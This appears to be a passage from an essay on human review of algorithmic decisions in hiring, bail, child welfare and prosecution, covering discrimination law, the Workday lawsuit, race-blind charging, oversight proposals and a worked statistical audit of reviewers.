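Discrimination law can apply to a biased reviewer's decisions. Suppose an employer's software recommends 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and managers, after reading every file, interview 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The managers have complied with a human-review rule, but if they rejected women because they were women, that is disparate treatment. Where disparate-impact law applies, the gap in interview rates alone may be enough to begin a claim.

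New Jersey completed rules on how such claims work in December 2025. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the rules follow the same steps as the stockroom example, so a complainant can win even against a necessary practice by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

The state's civil rights agency says the alternative need not work equally well. An employer cannot reject it merely because it takes somewhat more labour, time or money. This could bring people back into a process that an employer had automated. If staff reading the applications would pick good workers with a smaller gap than the software does, the cost of their time might not be a good enough reason to keep the software.

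The rules explicitly cover automated tools, even if an outside company built them. An employer must take reasonable steps to check a vendor's product, but doing so is not a complete defence if the product still discriminates. The guide gives the example of productivity-tracking software that penalises a worker for breaks the employer granted because of a disability. A reviewer with access to the worker's file might catch this, but the employer is liable under the same rules whether or not it has appointed a reviewer.

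Federal policy has gone the other way. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026), the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for effects alone sharply limits how federal agencies use the doctrine. An applicant in New Jersey can still rely on statistics that a federal agency may no longer act on, but an applicant in a state without a law like New Jersey's may have to sue without an agency's help.

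The report, by Robert VerBruggen, proposes keeping a narrower version of the doctrine for algorithms. A challenger would have to show that the algorithm uses factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or distorts job-related factors into stand-ins for a protected characteristic. This test would catch some bad models that a simple comparison of pass rates would miss. But because it tests what goes into the algorithm, it would not detect managers who override a sound score more often for one group.

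### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has depression and anxiety. He sent more than 100 job applications to employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, and he sued Workday rather than the employers. Some rejections arrived less than an hour after he applied, including one at 1:50am, according to Tech Times.

Workday argues that its software evaluates qualifications and employers make the choice. If that is right, the company supplies tools, and the people who used them should answer for any discrimination. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She wrote that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

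In May 2025 Lin let the case proceed provisionally on behalf of people aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. In March 2026 Lin rejected the argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also answer claims under California civil rights law and the federal disability law (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). One allegation is that the software used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. These rulings let the claims proceed but do not settle whether the software discriminated.

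Employers' records could help to establish whether they really choose. If recruiters often interviewed people whom the software had rated poorly, Workday's account is plausible. If they almost never did, the employers were like the British manager who glances at the red candidates. The rejection at 1:50am suggests automation, but it might have come from a simple filter that the employer set up for a required licence or degree, rather than from Workday's scoring.

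Montgomery argues that institutions choose whichever account shifts the blame away from them. Workday holds the humans responsible, while Air Canada blamed its chatbot, which had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. In 2024, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost.

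### Is there a case for a right to a human decision?

Montgomery's argument leads to a broader objection, that human-review duties can shield a flawed system. A reviewer who sees only finished recommendations, with hundreds more waiting, will approve nearly all of them, and the records will then show human decisions. If one turns out badly, the reviewer is blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

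Better working conditions would not solve the whole problem. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which overseers with training, authority and time still detected errors poorly. Organisations use algorithms partly for tasks that machines do better than people, such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, so it is odd to expect people to check that work. The reviewer's presence also makes the system easier to defend. When ICE's software stopped recommending release, a spokesman pointed out that staff could still override it, but this power had little effect on how many people ICE detained.

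Human review can also remove some of the affected person's rights. Under the British rules on automated decisions, a candidate rejected by software alone has a right to human review, but a candidate whom a manager has genuinely considered has no right to a further one, because the rules don't cover that decision. This is reasonable if the manager's judgment was good, but the manager's involvement can count as meaningful even if it was poor.

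The main defence of human review is that someone facing a serious decision has an interest in being heard by a person who can understand their explanation and act on it. Treating them only as a set of values in a model ignores that interest, even when the model is right, so the defence does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement. Software that measures output flags poor performance, while a manager who learns the reason can offer more time. The software does not record bereavement, and adding a field for it would not help with other circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

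Corrêa and colleagues also argue that oversight lets the law hold somebody responsible, since an AI system cannot be liable. This is true, but it is at least as good a reason to make the organisation answerable as it is to have a reviewer. They also warn that the AI Act risks putting a disproportionate burden on the individual overseer, "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

The argument from dignity is the better one, but it justifies less than organisations sometimes claim. It supports a conversation that can change the result, like the interview that distinguished the fourth Uber driver's case from the other three, but not a manager clicking through candidates marked red without hearing from them. Being heard by a prejudiced official does people little good, so people with a right to a human decision still need discrimination law.

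It is less clear that the hearing must come before the decision. Suppose the company with 10,000 applications lets software reject 9,900 people and offers a human review to anyone who asks. If 3 percent ask, staff can spend an hour on each case and use 297 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours for spending six minutes on every application. Those who ask get a far better hearing, but the arrangement helps only people who know they can ask. It also suits job applications better than Uber's suspensions, because a suspended driver loses income while waiting. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

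## Ways to hold decision-makers to account

Laws on human review let reviewers overrule a machine but seldom hold them accountable for how they use that power. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. WVTF's *Norfolk prosecutors partner with Harvard to test new AI tool* (2026) describes an arrangement that falls short of this. Prosecutors in Norfolk, Virginia, are helping Harvard researchers develop a "triage score", which would estimate how a decision such as a plea deal changes a person's risk of reoffending. No outside body will oversee how prosecutors use the score's recommendations. "My office and I are the safeguards ourselves," said Fatehi, the chief prosecutor, who promised to assess each case individually. The researchers plan to publish their findings, but they cannot overrule him.

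Virginia's voters can hold their chief prosecutors to account at elections, but elections may be a poor check on individual decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Anyone who judged them by how often they overrode the tool would have thought they had improved. A likely reason the judges became stricter is that voters can hear about mistaken releases but never about mistaken detentions.

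Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments should remove unnecessary discretion, then confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means limiting what an official may decide. Structuring it means controlling how the official decides within those limits, and checking it means having somebody else review the result. In a review of the book, the sociologist Reiss (1970) objected that Davis had no before-and-after evidence that these methods reduce injustice. Some evidence now exists for each method, though much of it is thin.

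### Limiting who may override, and when

An agency or legislature can restrict overrides by banning them, capping their number, reserving them for certain staff or allowing them in only one direction. These limits take little effort to enforce because software can block decisions that break them, but they also prevent good overrides.

In bail, a ban on all overrides may lose little by also stopping the judges who override well. Suppose the overrides of nine judges in ten each add three percentage points to the misconduct rate and those of the tenth remove three, which matches the average increase of 2.4 points in the mid-Atlantic study. A ban on all overrides would cut misconduct by 2.4 points. Letting only the tenth judge override would cut it by 2.7 points, just 0.3 more, and no court could reliably identify that judge.

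A ban on overrides would have done much more harm in Allegheny County, where screeners investigated many families whose scores were too low because of a database fault. The county would have acted on the wrong scores and had no reason to lift the ban until it discovered the fault.

One compromise is a one-way limit, which lets reviewers release people against the tool's recommendation but not detain them against it. In the first case in the override table near the start, reviewers were harsher on group B both when they released people and when they detained them. A one-way limit would cut the detention rates in that case from 18 and 25 percent to 14 and 17 percent, narrowing the gap from seven points to three. The remaining gap illustrates Davis's warning, which Reiss quotes, that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". The limit would also prevent reviewers from detaining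 people whom the tool had wrongly recommended releasing.

Staff can get around limits on their discretion, as some Virginia pretrial officers do with the state's guideline on overrides. Such limits also give more power to whoever sets the rules, and Davis perhaps trusted rule-makers too much. He admired the federal tax regulations for their detail, but that detail did not prevent the racial gap in tax audits.

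### Written criteria and reasons

A clearer instruction is enough to remove some discretion. For example, one line in a manual would settle how many hours a Virginia defendant must work to count as employed. An agency can write such definitions itself, and if it publishes them, defendants and their lawyers can object to them. But Reiss pointed out that a longer rulebook gives officials more discretion, because they have more rules to choose from. A clear criterion can also be discriminatory, as DOGE's keyword list was.

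A requirement to give reasons holds decision-makers to account for individual cases. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general recommended that ICE adopt a formal policy on when officers should use its risk tool and how they should document their reasons, especially when they departed from the tool's recommendation. ICE's software already prompted officers to explain disagreement, so the inspectors evidently wanted explanations that someone else could follow.

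This advice works less well at an agency whose tool no longer recommends release. Officers there have to justify each release in writing but can detain someone by simply agreeing with the tool, which gives busy officers a reason to detain. ICE could avoid this by requiring a specific reason for every discretionary detention, whatever the tool recommends.

Written reasons also do little good if nobody reads them or if they don't reflect the reviewer's thinking. A chatbot wrote the reasons in Fox's spreadsheet, so they didn't reflect the reviewer's thinking. A more useful log would record what the reviewer thought before seeing the tool's output, then the output, the final decision and the reason for any change. American prosecutors have tested a similar procedure, though they use it to hide race rather than a score.

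### Hiding race from the reviewer

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial run at a large district attorney's office. Software removed names, explicit mentions of race, some physical descriptions and locations from police reports of felonies. A prosecutor read the edited report and recorded a provisional decision on whether to charge the suspect. The prosecutor then read the full file and made the final decision, explaining any change in writing.

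Charging rates barely changed under blinding, but the researchers had already found little sign of unequal treatment in that office, so we can't conclude much about blinding from this result. The procedure might have more effect in a more biased office.

In 2022 California passed a law requiring prosecutors to make their initial charging decisions from case files with information about race redacted. Through public records requests, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, 2026) found that 29 of the 58 counties were using the researchers' own redaction software in early 2025 and 17 were using something else. Five admitted they were not complying, and seven did not reply. Prosecutors used the researchers' software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

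To test the software, the researchers collected police reports from across the United States. After redaction, 3.3 percent of the reports in the main test still contained a detail the law covers: a name, an explicit mention of race or a description of skin colour. Prosecutors' offices had reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7 percent of cases. The test was strict and counted some borderline details as leaks, but the difference suggests that users' complaints are a poor measure of how often a safeguard fails.

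Even a perfectly redacted report contains clues to the arrested person's race. The researchers had a language model rate the clues in each report, then used the ratings to predict whether the person was white. The table shows how often the prediction would be right about which of two people from the same county was white, when only one was. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the reader can see | Pairs ranked correctly |
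|---|---|
| The full report | 82% |
| The report after the redactions the law requires | 70% |
| The report after the software's extra redactions, mainly of locations | 63% |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence | 53% |

California's rule removes less than half of the avoidable information about race, because it leaves in details such as street addresses. The experiment used a model rather than prosecutors, who may be better or worse at guessing race. In the 2021 study, an expert reader of redacted reports guessed whether a Black person was involved about as well as a model that knew only the alleged offences.

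Nobody has yet reported whether the law makes charging fairer. In *Blind Justice*, a registered plan for a randomised trial, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) expected to need about 49,000 cases in five offices to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 90 percent cut in a gap of 2.75 percentage points. Walia and colleagues write that a trial has recently ended but do not give its results.

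Redacting race from the reports prosecutors read may reduce bias less than hoped. Lu and Mungan (2026) argue in *Contagious Discrimination* that bias in policing, charging and sentencing can interact across institutions even if the courtroom is race-blind. After redaction, a report about someone whom police stopped because of race will look like any other. Blinding may also prevent helpful uses of race. A prosecutor who thinks that heavy policing has inflated Black defendants' criminal records might give those records less weight, but only if they know who is Black. And prosecutors in a county where most suspects are Black may assume that every unnamed suspect is too, and so treat everybody alike but perhaps more harshly.

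Hiding characteristics such as nationality would be easy for some reviewers of algorithms. A Dutch official checking a flagged childcare claim needed to know whether the parent was legally resident, but not that the parent was Ghanaian. This cannot work for an operator who compares faces, because the operator has to see them.

### Second reviewers, appeals and inspectors

Davis thought a jury of twelve was better than a jury of one because its members would check each other's weaknesses. Reiss doubted that research on groups supported this. The face-matching studies suggest that working with a partner helps, though partners tend to make the same mistakes.

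A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they don't know what the first decided. Giving every case two independent reviews would double the work, but rechecking a random sample can be enough to deter carelessness. An office that handles 10,000 cases a year could recheck 5 percent of them in 50 hours, at six minutes each. The sample should include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the tool, because checking only overrides would miss reviewers who defer to it. Someone outside the reviewer's chain of command has to run the checks, because supervisors may share their staff's leanings, as they seem to have done at ICE. Somebody also has to make sure the checks happen. Most British police forces failed to complete the audits of face searches that they were required to do.

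Appeals cost less, because the people affected choose which cases get reviewed. They also produce evidence about reviewers. If an independent panel overturns 30 percent of one official's rejections and 10 percent of another's, the agency should look at the first official's work. But the evidence is one-sided, because nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour. People can only contest reasons they have seen, so Davis wanted agencies to tell applicants for visas or bank charters why they were refused and let them reply.

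An outside inspector can examine cases that nobody has appealed. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) proposes independent state and local agencies to regulate the algorithms that American governments use for public benefits. Private companies build many of these tools. Courts protect the companies' trade secrets and state open-records laws are weak, so even a badly flawed tool may escape scrutiny.

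Existing inspectors have a mixed record. The British police inspectorate examined face searches only after a minister asked it to, and the Dutch data protection regulator, which the tax authority had misled, took more than four years to impose a fine. Reiss was more pessimistic and described the history of regulatory commissions as one of "co-optation", in which the regulated take over the regulator. Inspectors who can seize records without waiting for a complaint, and whose budget does not depend on the agencies they inspect, should be harder to mislead or co-opt.

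Publishing the threshold is the easiest check. The agency that sets it could announce each change along with the expected error rates for each group. A reasonable objection in fraud control is that a published threshold might help cheats stay just below it. This is of little concern for police face searches, where the threshold is still secret, because knowing it would not help a burglar much.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

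All these methods assume that people can oversee the algorithm if somebody makes them do it properly. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks agencies should have to prove that. Part of the problem is workload. As Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him, "they have many cases to review". Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

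1. An agency justifies using an algorithm for the decision at all, and shows evidence that the form of human oversight it proposes will work.
2. The public reviews that justification through a democratic process and has to approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm.

Norfolk has done part of this. Researchers will track what happens when prosecutors use the triage score, but the city council voted only on whether to accept a $38,251 grant for a data analyst and has no say in how prosecutors use the tool.

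*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) similarly proposes that Europe require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use of AI. The simplest test compares the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. Walter also describes an experiment in which an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on the outcomes of their past decisions did improve them. Allegheny's screeners and the European recruiters get little or no such feedback.

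Walter presents this as a reply to Green, who he thinks wants to abandon human oversight. Green would allow oversight backed by evidence, so their disagreement seems smaller than Walter suggests. The main practical difference is that Green also wants a public vote or something like it. In Britain, that might have exposed the bias in the police face search software much earlier.

In The Parliament Magazine, Walter calls for randomised trials, but the trial of race-blind charging needed tens of thousands of cases, and a county that screens 500 reports a year could never run one that large. Small agencies could pool their cases, as the five prosecutors' offices planned to. They could also run a simpler test by giving reviewers past cases in which testers have deliberately made some scores wrong, then counting how many the reviewers correct. The Allegheny fault tested reviewers this way by accident.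 Reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, though, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a fail.

It is also difficult to prove that oversight works before anybody has used the system. The best evidence comes from live cases, so a strict reading of Green's rule would keep out tools that agencies have not yet tested. Requiring proof first would have denied children in the Colorado experiment the apparent benefit of the risk score. A limited trial, with an end date and a control group, would avoid most of this problem.

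Public approval is a limited safeguard. ICE removed the release recommendation after an elected president's order, and detained immigrants cannot vote. Approval also covers only the version that people examined. An agency could win approval for a tool and then change it with a software update, as ICE changed its tool, unless each significant change needed a new review.

### Who takes the blame

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blamed a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, and shields the system and the people who designed and managed it from blame.

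One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

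Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its safety driver to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors considered charging the driver, whose job was to do nothing for long periods and then react instantly.

The idea can excuse too much if it is applied to everyone who works with a machine. The Welsh police operator who picked the man ranked 32nd on the software's list had full control over that choice. A British investigator who receives a match without its score, and has never been trained in what a match means, has much less control. It is useful to ask what each person could have known and done in the time they had.

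Blaming people for things they don't control can also make their decisions worse, as it did when Virginia pretrial officers recommended detention to protect themselves. An agency that tracks each reviewer's overrides should therefore also publish who chose the threshold, how many cases each reviewer handles and how often the tool is wrong. Without that information, junior staff will mostly take the blame for the bias found in the log.

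### A court's audit of 62 murder cases

In July 2026 a California judge ruled on whether a prosecutor's office had treated Black defendants more harshly, with very few cases as evidence. Under the state's Racial Justice Act, defendants must show that prosecutors sought more serious charges more often against people of their race than against similar defendants of other races. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

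Two Black men charged with murder in Yolo County used this law to challenge the "special circumstances" in their case, which exposed them to the death penalty or life without parole. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026) reports that the district attorney's office added special circumstances for 6 of 13 Black defendants, 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants and 5 of 19 white defendants between 2012 and 2024. These groups add up to 62 people, but the article gives a total of 57.

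The rates were 46 percent for Black defendants, 47 percent for Hispanic defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. If race had played no part, a gap between Black and white defendants at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in five. The expert witnesses disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Judge Catherine Rayhill struck out the special circumstances, partly because the office had not given race-neutral reasons for the difference. Small numbers matter less when an office has to explain such a difference, and an office that had recorded its reason for each charge could have shown those reasons to the judge.

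Prosecutors got around the ruling by having the case dismissed on the day the trial should have started and immediately filing it again. According to Davis Vanguard's *After Historic Racial Justice Act Ruling, Yolo DA Dismisses, Refiles Murder Case* (2026), the defence says the new complaint contains the same special circumstances. Prosecutors also tried to have Rayhill removed from the new case, but she refused. Harvard Kennedy School's *Blind charging* lists Yolo County among the first places to pilot race-blind charging. That might not have helped these defendants, because prosecutors may exclude homicides, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

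### A worked audit

The same problem of small numbers affects audits of individual reviewers. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to three reviewers, and an auditor counts how often each released people whom the tool had recommended detaining. All the figures are made up.

| Reviewer | Group A: recommended for detention | Group A: released | Group B: recommended for detention | Group B: released | Gap |
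|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 | 3 (15%) | 15 points |
| 2 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 20 | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 (22.5%) | 20 | 6 (30%) | −7.5 points |
| All | 120 | 31 (25.8%) | 60 | 14 (23.3%) | 2.5 points |

Reviewer 1 released people in group A twice as often as people in group B, but this difference could be due to chance. Two more releases in group B would have cut the gap from 15 percentage points to 5. If Reviewer 1 had chosen 15 people to release without regard to group, three or fewer would have come from group B about 17 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 36 points against group B to 6 points in its favour.

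Singling out the reviewer with the largest gap weakens the evidence further. If all three reviewers were fair, there would still be a 43 percent chance that at least one showed a gap this large against group B. With 20 fair reviewers, the chance would be 98 percent, so an agency that disciplined the reviewer with the largest gap whenever it was this large would almost always discipline someone who was fair.

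The combined row is also inconclusive. It shows almost no gap, but the gaps for Reviewers 1 and 3 are in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Even for the whole office, the margin of error runs from about 16 points against group B to 11 points in its favour.

With ten times as many cases and the same percentages, Reviewer 1's gap would be between about 8 and 22 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, an auditor needs about 280 detention recommendations for one reviewer. For a gap of five points, the auditor needs about 2,500. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the average judge saw only about 100 such recommendations in three and a half years.

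Random assignment makes it fair to compare the three reviewers with each other, but not to compare the two groups, because group B's files may contain more threats to witnesses and the tool may overrate one group. The audit also leaves out people whom reviewers detained against a recommendation to release them, which would need a second table. Once reviewers know that someone is monitoring the percentages, they can even them out by releasing a few more people from group B, whether or not those are the right people to release.

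The auditor can learn more by having a second reviewer read the files of the 45 people Reviewer 1 kept in detention, 28 from group A and 17 from group B. The files would be in mixed order, with names, race and the first decision removed. At ten minutes each, this would take seven and a half hours. If the second reviewer would have released similar shares of both groups, the original gap probably came from the facts of the cases or from chance. If the second reviewer would have released a much larger share of group B, the auditor can ask Reviewer 1 to explain each of those detentions.
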